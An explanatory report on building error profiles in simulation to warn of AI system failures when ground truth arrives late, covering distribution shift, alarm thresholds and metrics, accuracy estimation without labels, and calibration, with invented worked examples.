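# Error profiles from simulation as early warnings of AI failure when the right answers are not yet known

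## What can be watched when the right answers arrive late or never?

An error profile records how often an AI system fails under each condition and what its warning signals read at the time. Engineers build the profile where they know the outcomes, usually in a simulation. They then watch for the readings that accompanied failures once the system is deployed, where outcomes come late or not at all.

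In lending, for example, a bank's model scores an applicant, and the bank learns whether the score was right when the borrower repays or stops paying. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for British lenders, gives 12 to 18 months as the usual wait. If something damages the model this March, the newest loans with known outcomes will date from last March or earlier, when the model still worked. The bank's latest accuracy figure will be correct for those loans but won't measure how the model performs now, so the bank may keep lending with a damaged model for a year before the figure changes.

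To shorten the wait, Fair4All Finance suggests that lenders count the borrowers who miss two payments within six months instead of those who default within twelve. This halves the delay, but it measures a different outcome, and lenders still have to make loans for six months, which is a long time, before they see the results.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for right answers the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine. Even software teams with relatively quick feedback complain of the wait. An engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said feedback was "always delayed by at least 2 weeks". Some answers never come. A firm that stops looking after a fixed period misses any later outcomes, which *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026)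 treats as censoring. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and text from a language model often has no reference answer. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, list missing ground truth among the main barriers to checking that a deployed system still works.

### The basic terms

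Ground truth, which researchers also call labels, means the correct answers or real outcomes that people use to judge a model's outputs. A warning signal is any quantity that engineers can compute without ground truth while the system runs.

The most familiar warning signal is confidence, the model's own estimate of the probability that its output is right. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A model can rank cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a credit model gives safe borrowers a 2% chance of default and risky ones 4%, when the true rates are 4% and 8%. A bank that prices its loans by these estimates will lose money, even though the model ranks the two groups correctly.

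Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean. An engineer who watches only the mean would see no difference between confidence readings of 80, 80, 80 and 80 and readings of 60, 100, 60 and 100. Both sets have a mean of 80, but the variance is 0 for the first and 400 for the second.

An error profile records such readings alongside known failures. In an invented example, a car left its lane 120 times in 1,000 simulated drives through fog, and its confidence averaged 61% in the ten seconds before it did so, compared with 88% in the other drives. If a real car in fog shows 61% confidence, its operator has reason to worry before anything has gone wrong.

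### Three ways for the data to change

A model may fail after deployment because the data it receives differ from the data it was trained or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift. There are three basic kinds, defined in terms of the inputs, X, and the right answer, Y.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. A lender starts advertising to students, and its applicants become younger. A student with a given income and credit history is as likely to repay as before.
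- **Label shift** is a change in the mix of answers, P(Y), while the cases behind each answer look as they did. A criminal gang doubles the number of fraudulent card payments, and each new fraud resembles the old ones.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input, P(Y | X). Interest rates rise, and an applicant who would have repaid last year now defaults, with the same income and the same history on the form.

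Only covariate shift is plainly visible without labels. Label shift is partly visible, because more fraud means more payments that look like fraud. Concept shift may not be visible at all. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by injecting shifts of known kinds and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A monitor that combined several label-free signals caught covariate shift, and mixtures that included it, every time. It never caught concept shift when the inputs stayed the same. The perfect detection of covariate shift partly reflects how large he made the shifts. The failure to detect concept shift is more informative, because a proof discussed later in this report shows that no monitor of this kind can do better without assumptions about what has changed.

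With real data, a fault in the data pipeline can look like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or two database tables may have failed to join and the system may have filled the gaps with zeros, in which case the model's input data are wrong but subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

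### Estimating, detecting and predicting

Monitoring an AI system can mean estimating the model's accuracy on a batch of cases, detecting whether something has changed, or predicting whether the current run will fail. A method that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

Leest and colleagues used the streaming example to compare two ways of estimating accuracy without current labels. Importance weighting uses old, labelled records and gives more weight to those that resemble the current users, assuming that similar users behave as before. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and carries the old label across, assuming that only the recorded values have changed. The baseline was to assume that accuracy had not changed. The figures below are average errors in the estimated F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

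| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds and otherwise does worse than using no method. In all three rows, an engineer could see that listening had dropped, but this did not help in choosing the right column.

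Detection is less demanding, and it has a strict version and a loose one. The strict version, described in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. It must keep the probability of a false alarm below a set limit and should raise true alarms quickly. The loose version tests only whether the new data differ from the old, which is much easier but much less informative. When a lender launches a new loan product, for example, its scores will shift, but the model may handle the new customers perfectly well. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers models for tables of data, calls its measure of difference "unsigned" because it gives the size of a change but not whether the change does harm. Some failures also never appear as a detectable shift, as Leest, Raibulet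 and colleagues (2025) note in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies.

*The prophet's rite of passage* (Keidar and Yaniv, 2025), which discusses medical alarms, defines prediction as a statement that an event is likely for a particular person within a particular time, whereas detection means recognising that the event is happening now. Similarly, a monitor watching a robot halfway through a task must predict whether this attempt will fail while there is still time to stop it.

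A method can estimate how often a system fails without being able to tell which cases will fail, and the reverse is also possible. An estimate that 900 of 1,000 loans will be repaid can be exactly right without identifying any of the 100 that won't be. A predictor can rank a robot's runs perfectly by danger and still get the overall failure rate wrong, because halving every score changes the estimated rate but not the ranking.

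### What practitioners watch

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies of monitoring, 100 from the academic literature and 36 from sources such as company blogs, preprints and tool documentation. Nearly half of the studies described monitoring that needs no ground truth (the review's own summary makes it a majority). The label-free signals are of four sorts:

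- statistical comparisons of old and new data
- the model's confidence and related measures of uncertainty
- disagreement with a second model trained for the same task
- the output of another model trained to predict the first one's errors.

Some of these signals are used much more often than others. In the review's tables, 19 studies track changes in the input data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two sets of values. This is only one of many such tests in use. To monitor performance itself, 28 studies compute accuracy from labels, eight train an error predictor, six use confidence or another measure of uncertainty, and one compares predictions with a second model's. So when labels are missing, studies usually test for change instead, which is the loose kind of detection. Naveed and colleagues warn that the shifts these tests find may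 not affect performance.

Alarm thresholds are often set by convention. Lenders commonly use the population stability index, which compares the current share of customers in each score band with the share at an earlier date. Fair4All Finance reports a convention of treating 10% as a moderate trigger and 25% as a severe one, but neither threshold is tied to a particular loss of accuracy.

The review gives a limited picture of current practice. Its literature search ended in early 2025, and it excludes studies of large language models and papers that only present a new drift detector. It also uses "label drift" to mean both a change in the model's predictions and a change in the true labels. A bank can check its model's predictions for drift right away, but it can't check the true labels until borrowers repay or default.

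### How to score an alarm

Whichever signal a monitor uses, someone has to choose the level that triggers an alarm. The table below shows invented data for ten runs by a delivery robot. The alarm sounds when the robot's warning score reaches 0.60.

| Run | Highest score | Alarm at | Failure at | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 120 s | 200 s | 80 s |
| 2 | 0.81 | 90 s | 140 s | 50 s |
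| 3 | 0.72 | 60 s | none | – |
| 4 | 0.66 | 150 s | none | – |
| 5 | 0.64 | 178 s | 180 s | 2 s |
| 6 | 0.41 | none | none | – |
| 7 | 0.35 | none | 95 s | missed |
| 8 | 0.28 | none | none | – |
| 9 | 0.22 | none | none | – |
| 10 | 0.15 | none | none | – |

Recall is the share of failures that the alarm caught, here three of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a failure, here three of five, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of trouble-free runs in which the alarm sounded, here two of six, or 33%. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the failure, and its median here is 50 seconds.

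All of these depend on the threshold. At 0.30 the alarm would catch every failure, but the false alarm rate would rise to 50%. Which setting is better depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For a system that steers taxiing aircraft, *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) gives recall more weight than precision, because a missed violation may endanger people, while a false alarm may cause an emergency stop and delay the flight.

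AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has four failures and six successes, which make 24 pairs. Runs 1 and 2 outscore all six successes, run 5 outscores four and run 7 outscores three. That is 19 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is useful for comparing signals, but it is not enough to run a robot, because it does not show where to set the alarm or how much notice the alarm will give.

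Readers should also check what an author means by "false alarm rate". *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit* uses it to mean the share of alarms that are false, which in the table is 40% (two of five) rather than 33%. The two figures are close here only because the invented robot fails often, and they can be very far apart when failures are rare.

Timing causes the most trouble. Run 5 counts as a success for the alarm, but an operator who needs ten seconds to take over can't use a two-second warning. Keidar and Yaniv describe an alarm 20 seconds before a cardiac arrest, which is correct but too late for any ambulance. They propose working out how much notice the response to an alarm needs, and counting an alarm as a success only if it gives that much. Under that rule, the robot's recall drops from 75% to 50%. They would also count false alarms by the needless actions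 they cause, so thirty false alarms in an hour that send out one ambulance would count as one.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark from real driving, applies this kind of rule to warnings that control is about to pass between the driver and the car's automation. In one task, at one false alarm per hour of driving, the better of two models caught 7.3% of these handovers, or 4.1% if the warning had to come at least two seconds ahead.

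*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports a monitor for robots that raised an early alarm in 48% of the failing attempts at a set of simulated tasks. An alarm counted as early if it came in less time than the fastest successful attempt at the same task took. By then the robot may already have made a mistake that it cannot undo.

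## How is an error profile built in simulation?

Engineers build an error profile in six steps:

1. Choose the conditions to vary, such as the light, the weather or the wording of a question.
2. Run the system many times under each condition.
3. Record the outcome of each run together with the warning signals from that run.
4. Fit a map from signals to error, which is a formula or small model that takes the readings and returns an expected accuracy or a risk of failure.
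5. Set the level at which the alarm sounds.
6. Test the result on conditions that played no part in the fit.

For an image classifier, the simulation can be a set of labelled photographs that a program has darkened, rotated or blurred, rather than a virtual world. A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the original label still applies and nobody has to relabel it.

Some monitors skip the fourth step. They only set a threshold on the raw signal, usually based on runs in which nothing went wrong, and don't estimate the exact error rate.

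### AutoEval, a worked example

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) is an early and clear example of the full procedure. Deng and Zheng wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a batch of unlabeled images, a task they named automatic model evaluation, or AutoEval.

Deng and Zheng did this for two classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits and was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of them. The other sorted photographs into 12 classes, such as dog, bus and bottle, and was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each classifier, they set aside labelled images that were not used in training and made altered copies of the whole set. For each copy, they cut out the digit or object in every image and pasted it onto a patch of an unrelated photograph. They then picked three of six transformations (contrast, rotation,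 colour, brightness, sharpness and shifting the image sideways or up and down) and applied them at random strengths.

They repeated this until they had 3,000 altered sets of digits and 1,600 of photographs. They used 2,000 of the digit sets and 1,000 of the photograph sets for fitting, and kept the rest for checking. Since every image kept its label, they could compute the classifier's true accuracy on every set.

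The warning signal was the distance between an altered set and the original training data. Deng and Zheng did not compare pixels. They compared features, the numbers that the classifier computes in its second-last layer, just before it picks a class. They summarised each set of images by the mean of every feature, μ, and by a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely each feature spreads and how the features vary together. The Fréchet distance between the training data (marked 0) and a new set is then

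FD = ‖μ₀ − μ‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ − 2(Σ₀Σ)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term grows as the two spreads become less alike. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₀ − μ)² + (σ₀ − σ)², where σ₀ and σ are the standard deviations.

Each altered set gave one point on a graph of accuracy against distance. The rank correlation between the two was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. A value of −1 would mean that the more distant of any two sets always had the lower accuracy, so ordering the sets by increasing distance came close to ordering them from most to least accurate.

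Deng and Zheng then fitted two maps from signal to accuracy. The simpler one was a straight line, accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × FD. It has only two numbers to learn, and 50 altered sets were enough to fit it. The other was a small neural network, which needed far more sets. Its inputs were the distance, the mean of every feature and a compressed summary of the covariances.

The real test sets were image collections that other people had photographed or scanned, with no artificial changes. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, USPS contains scanned digits, and the other three contain ordinary photographs. All figures are percentages.

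| Real collection | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 26.28 | 27.52 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 50.14 | 64.11 |
| Pascal | 86.13 | 83.87 | 87.76 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 79.77 | 89.39 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 83.19 | 91.82 |

The line predicted accuracy to within one point on SVHN, which is impressive given that the classifier's accuracy there had fallen to a quarter. But its predictions were about 14 points too low on both USPS and Caltech, and it ranked Caltech last of the three photograph collections when the classifier did best on it. The neural network was much better, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 1.46 points on digits and 3.04 on photographs, compared with 9.87 and 8.62 for the line. These averages cover only two digit collections and three photograph collections, so they are encouraging but not strong evidence.

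A cruder method did even better on the photographs. Deng and Zheng estimated accuracy as the share of images that the classifier classified with more than 70% confidence. The typical error was 1.49 percentage points, but it rose to 6.96 with a cut-off of 90%. On digits, it was at least 18 points at every cut-off they tried. Without labels, an engineer cannot know which cut-off to use.

The line's accuracy prediction for Caltech was too low because Caltech's pictures are unusually easy. They show one large object on a plain background, while the COCO scenes are cluttered. Plain backgrounds were unfamiliar, so the distance was large, and the line gives a low predicted accuracy when the distance is large.

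### One distance, two causes

In an invented example, a warehouse sorts parcels with a camera and a classifier. Its engineers take labelled pictures of parcels, blur them by different amounts, and measure the distance d and the classifier's accuracy at each blur level.

| Blur | Distance d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% |
| Light | 10 | 90% |
| Medium | 20 | 85% |
| Heavy | 40 | 75% |

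The points lie on the line 95 − 0.5d. A month later, a new unlabeled batch comes in at d = 26, where the line gives 95 − 13 = 82%. This triggers the alarm if the engineers have set it at 85%.

Suppose the classifier uses only two features, sharpness and background brightness, and their spreads stay the same. The distance is then the sum of the squared changes in the two means. Dust on the lens might move mean sharpness by 5 and mean brightness by 1, which gives 25 + 1 = 26. Here the reading of 82% is right, and the lens needs cleaning.

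Now suppose the lens is clean but the warehouse has replaced its grey conveyor belt with a white one. Brightness moves by 5 and sharpness by 1, which gives 5² + 1² = 26. The classifier still sorts roughly 95% of parcels correctly, but the distance is the same as for the dusty lens, so the engineers get the same reading of 82% and the same alarm.

The engineers fitted their line only to blurred pictures, so its predictions assume that blur caused every distance. If they added belts of many colours to the simulation, the points near d = 26 would be scattered between 82% and 95%, and they could see that the line was unreliable there. To tell blur from a change in belt colour, they would also have to enter the changes in sharpness and brightness into the fit separately instead of adding them up. This is probably why Deng and Zheng's neural network, which received the mean of every feature, came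 within about four points on Caltech, while the line was off by 14. Deng and Zheng suggest that some of the altered sets already had plain backgrounds, a large distance and high accuracy, so the network could learn that this combination is harmless.

### From one model to many

An AutoEval fit applies to only one classifier, because the features come from inside that classifier. A firm comparing ten models therefore has to build ten profiles. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, a system intended to avoid this. It learns from a pool of models how accuracy tends to fall with distance, then adjusts quickly to a new model.

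They applied it to image classifiers and to text-to-SQL, in which a language model turns a plain-language question into a database query. For text-to-SQL, they varied the structure of the database, the complexity of the query and the phrasing of the question, from formal to vague. For the images, they used a generative model to change the lighting, materials, camera, background or surroundings. A separate model then checked that each edited picture still matched its label, because an edit that changed the object itself would leave a wrong label in the ground truth. This produced about 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images, at an estimated cost of $946. They drew 30,000 sets of 10,000 examples each from these.

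MetaEvaluator uses the Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein distances. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to rare examples, such as an unusual kind of query, and the sliced Wasserstein distance detects shifts in particular directions. A small neural network takes all three distances, plus a list of 512 numbers that represents the model being tested, and estimates the model's accuracy. For a new model, the network stays the same and only the 512 numbers change. This takes one to two minutes, compared with about three hours for two rival methods that retrain for each model.

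MetaEvaluator's estimates of text-to-SQL accuracy were off by an average of 3.66 percentage points on five language models outside the pool, compared with 12.02 for AutoEval and 9.61 for the best rival. Its average error on image classifiers was 3.76 points, compared with 11.80 for AutoEval. Pham and colleagues also tested models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, without using their inner features. They instead extracted features from the models' text outputs with BERT, a separate language model, and the average error rose only to 4.71 points.

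With an average error of about four points, the method can detect a model's drop from 85% to 65% on a new database. It is too imprecise to separate two models that differ by two points, which firms picking a model need to do more often. The method also still needs labels, because every new model must first run on labelled sets so that the system can adjust the 512 numbers. Only the firm's own data can go unlabelled.

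### Choosing what to vary when the system moves

A car's steering changes where the car is and so what its camera records next, whereas a classifier's answer to one picture does not affect the next picture. Engineers testing a driving system therefore need a simulator that responds to the system's actions.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, added adjustable rain, fog and snow to Udacity's driving simulator, along with a change from day to night. Rain, for example, could range from 100 to 10,000 drops a second. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each, testing three driving models on three tracks in eight conditions: normal sunshine, four single changes (darkness, rain, snow and fog) and three combinations of darkness with weather.

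They also had to decide what counted as an error. Nobody knows the single correct steering angle for a given bend, and a car can be slightly off at every moment and still drive safely. So they counted crashes and departures from the road rather than errors in individual angles. The simulator recorded each of these events automatically, then put the car back on the track.

To match these outcomes with the warning signals, they cut each recording into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. They labelled a window dangerous if a failure followed it after a gap of another 50 frames, or more than four seconds. The gap represented the time a driver or backup system would need to react. They discarded the 60 frames after each failure, when the car was recovering.

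Weather is convenient to vary, but it changes the images, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images will react to it. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore added driving models with deliberate defects, such as poor training. These models drove in ordinary sunshine, so the images looked normal and only the driving was bad. SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco and Calzana had built to detect unfamiliar images, caught 95% of failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those by defective models.

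Staged failures may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested a monitor for surgical robots on 320 failed runs. They caused 230 of the failures themselves by forcing the gripper open, tying down the tissue, freezing the camera or painting blood over the image. The other 90 were the robot's own mistakes. With the better of two cameras, the monitor caught 98.7% of the staged failures and 87.8% of the natural ones, so an engineer who tested it only on staged failures would overestimate how well it works.

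When several things change at once, it is hard to know which caused a failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic, but only one contains a targeted change, which is one of 17 kinds. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a roadworks site might lack its warning sign.

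Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by a relative average of 22.8% between the normal route and the changed one. For example, SimLingo's rate went from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative drop of 30.6%. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so almost all of them were drivable.

The pairs also show what the models relied on. The model PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, but its score dropped from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a roadworks site and left only the big warning sign. TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. For the four best models, a combined driving score fell by an average of 53.6% in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping for a completely blocked road, but by only 7.2% where the car had to slow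 down or stop for something that looked different.

*Fail2Drive* measures how well the models drive but does not test warning signals. To turn it into an error profile, an engineer would need to log confidence or another signal on the same routes. The pairs would be very useful for this because they would show how much the signal moves when the only difference is a harmless change, and how much it moves when the change is dangerous.

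### Setting the alarm from normal runs

Failures are rare and, with real robots, expensive to produce, so many engineers set the alarm threshold using only normal runs. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate, then set the threshold at the score that normal runs exceed at that rate.

One way to do this is to fit a curve to the scores. SelfOracle's score is a reconstruction error. A neural network compresses each camera image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and the score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than images like those in its training data, so unfamiliar images score higher. Stocco and Calzana assumed that the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, so the sum of the squared errors would roughly follow a Gamma distribution, which covers positive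 numbers and has a long right tail.

The curve has two parameters, a shape and a rate, which were 15 and 392 for one set of sunny driving data. The average score is the shape divided by the rate, which here is 0.038. For a false alarm rate of ε, the threshold is F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. If ε is 1%, the threshold for this data is about 0.065.

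The best version of the monitor had a false alarm rate quite close to its target. With the target at 5%, the alarm sounded in 4.6% of normal windows, and with the target at 1%, it sounded in 0.2%. Another version, which predicted each frame from the frames before it, produced no false alarms at the 5% target because its threshold was too high, and it caught only about 10% of the failures.

A fitted curve also lets engineers set target false-alarm rates that they cannot check. Grewal and colleagues tried targets as low as one false alarm in 100,000 windows. Driving through that many one-second windows would take almost 28 hours, but they set the threshold for each of their three sets of tests from one sunny simulation. The far end of the tail therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

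Conformal prediction avoids that assumption. Huang and colleagues collected 19 successful runs of each surgical task and noted the highest warning score in each run. The general rule is to sort the N peaks from lowest to highest and take the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the false alarm rate that the engineer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a rate of 5%, this is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks.

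If the next successful run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the 20 runs could equally well have come in any order, it is as likely as any other to have the highest peak. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting off the alarm, however the scores are distributed. When Huang and colleagues tested the thresholds on 80 new successful runs, the better camera gave two false alarms, or 2.5%. They also trained the monitor four times from different random starting points, and the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%.

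By the same reasoning, an engineer needs at least 19 runs for a rate of 5% and 99 for a rate of 1%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) used 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only ten for each real one. With ten runs, the lowest rate the rule can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. This is a strong practical reason to calibrate in simulation, where runs are easier to collect, provided that the scores behave the same way on the real robot.

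Some papers don't use the exact rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a threshold at the plain 90% quantile of the peaks, without the added 1. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, also uses an uncorrected quantile and therefore describes its false alarm level as approximate. The difference is small with many runs but large with few. If an engineer has ten runs and wants a 10% false alarm rate, the exact rule puts the threshold at the highest peak. The plain quantile may put it at the second highest, which a new successful run will exceed 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time.

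The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which is easily violated. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour among the reasons it may not strictly hold after deployment. The paper also points out that readings close together in time are not independent. Taking one peak per run deals with this dependence within a run, but not with gradual changes across runs, such as a gripper that loosens a little every day.

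Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers could also meet the 5% limit. To find out how many failures a threshold will catch, engineers need to test it on some failures.

Römer and colleagues compared several kinds of threshold. Warning scores often start low and rise during a task, so a fixed threshold can be too lax at the beginning. They also tried setting the threshold at each moment from the scores of successful runs at the same point. On average over five tasks, this moving threshold caught 91% of failures, against 59% for the fixed one, but it also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, against 13%. It has no guarantee for the run as a whole, because each new moment is another chance for a false alarm.

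### Testing on conditions left out of the fit

A profile will usually look accurate when it is tested on the conditions used to build it. Deng and Zheng's 1,000 spare digit sets and 600 spare photograph sets came from the same six transformations as the rest, so they could only test new combinations of those transformations. For a harder test, Deng and Zheng edited the real photographs in ways they had kept out of the fit, including cutting out patches, slanting the image and changing the colour temperature. The straight line still did well on six of nine collections but failed on the three versions of Caltech. The neural network had a smaller error than the line on all nine.

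Pham and colleagues measured how the error in their estimates changes when the simulation covers less. The average error was 3.06 points when the pool of reference models included at least three quarters of the model designs in the test, and 7.47 points when it included less than a quarter. Cutting the variety of the simulated data to a quarter or less had a similar effect, with an error of 6.84 points. The estimates worsened gradually, but a user could not tell from an individual estimate that it was one of the worse ones.

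Thresholds need the same kind of test. Stocco and Calzana set theirs to give 5% false alarms. Among windows that did not lead to a failure, it gave 4.6% in sunshine but 11.9% on the tracks with changed light and weather, where the images were unfamiliar enough to set off the alarm.

For this reason, a test should include changes that the system can handle. Römer and colleagues sorted their robot runs into four groups, according to whether the situation was familiar and whether the robot succeeded. If a signal is higher for successes in unfamiliar situations than for failures in familiar ones, it is measuring novelty rather than danger. Their two signals, one based on the robot's observations and one on its planned actions, were on average higher for those failures.

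Any simulation will miss some conditions. Deng and Zheng give the example of a batch in which no object belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. Every answer would be wrong, but the fit would still return an estimate of accuracy. They suggest a separate check to reject such batches before estimating accuracy.

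## Does falling confidence show that accuracy is falling?

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability and picks the most probable one. Its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks, which is different from a percentage that a language model writes in its reply. Confidence often falls when accuracy does, but the two can fall by very different amounts, and accuracy can also fall while confidence stays the same.

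### Three estimates from the same readings

Suppose a recycling plant sorts bottles with a camera and a classifier. On labelled pictures, the classifier was right 90% of the time and its mean confidence was 94%. A month later, its mean confidence on new, unlabelled pictures has fallen to 88%. Engineers have three common ways to estimate current accuracy from these figures.

Average confidence is the simplest. The estimate is the mean confidence on the new pictures, which is 88%.

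Difference of confidence, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates the new accuracy by subtracting the drop in mean confidence from the old accuracy. If the old accuracy was 90% and mean confidence fell from 94% to 88%, the estimate is 90 − (94 − 88) = 84%. Guillory and colleagues also fitted a regression to artificially shifted data, but this simple version doesn't need one.

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The engineers go back to the labelled pictures and look for a threshold that puts as many pictures below it as the classifier got wrong. The classifier got 10% wrong, so they need the level that 10% of the pictures fall below, which might be a confidence of 71%. If 18% of the new pictures fall below 71%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.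 (The same paper gives the formula for difference of confidence with "error" where "accuracy" should stand, so that falling confidence would seem to lower the error.)

The three answers differ because each method assumes that something different has stayed the same. Average confidence assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the new pictures, which is doubtful here because it was four points overconfident on the old ones. Difference of confidence assumes that the classifier is still four points overconfident. It is more accurate than average confidence if the classifier is now more than two points overconfident.

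ATC makes a less obvious assumption, that on the new data there will be as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. Say there were 1,000 labelled pictures, so 100 wrong answers and 100 pictures below the threshold. Perhaps 60 of the wrong answers fell below 71% and 40 were above it, and those 40 were balanced by 40 right answers that fell below it.

Deng and Zheng left open how to choose the confidence cut-off. ATC solves this by setting the cut-off from the labelled data.

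### When average confidence is right

Researchers long used average confidence only as a baseline for their own methods to beat. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, meaning it is right on average, if the model is calibrated on the new data.

The idea of the proof is simple. Sort the new cases into groups by confidence. If the model is calibrated, its accuracy in each group equals the group's confidence. Overall accuracy is the average of these rates, weighted by the size of each group, and this is also the mean confidence. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the confidence, then

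P(C = 1) = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = E[S]

where E means the average over the new data. The first step holds for any model, and the second holds only if the model is calibrated.

The estimate also varies less as the batch grows. The variance of the mean confidence over n independent cases is at most 1/(4n), so with 500 cases its standard deviation is at most about 2.2 percentage points.

Kivimäki and colleagues also worked out confidence intervals for the accuracy of a batch, which are ranges that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. They treat each prediction as the toss of a biased coin, with the model's confidence as the chance of a right answer. With three predictions at 90%, 80% and 70%, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. The chance of exactly two is 39.8%, of one 9.2% and of none 0.6%. The number of right answers follows a Poisson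 binomial distribution, which software can compute quickly even for large batches. The 95% interval leaves out the most extreme 2.5% at each end of this distribution.

For 500 bottles, each with a confidence of 88%, the interval runs from about 85% to 91%, which includes the old accuracy of 90%. So even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the recycling plant could not tell from one batch of 500 whether accuracy had dropped.

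Kivimäki and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data that were calibrated by construction. They drew each confidence score at random, then used it as the probability that the answer was right. Over 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The accuracy estimates were also right on average as true accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%.

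ATC's accuracy estimates were too low on the same data, and they got worse as the shift grew. This is probably because ATC counts every case below the threshold as a whole error. If a calibrated classifier assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 new bottles and the threshold is 71%, ATC counts 100 errors, although the classifier would label about 70 of the bottles correctly.

These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show whether real models stay calibrated.

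### Why calibration tends to fail

Calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as the model, so a change in the mix can break it. Suppose the bottle classifier gave exactly 80% confidence to 200 of the labelled pictures, half showing clean bottles and half crushed ones. It was right on 95 of the clean bottles and 65 of the crushed ones, or 80% overall, so it was perfectly calibrated on these pictures. Then a new supplier starts to send loads in which nine out of ten of the bottles given 80% confidence are crushed. The classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of bottle, but it is now right on only 68% of this group.

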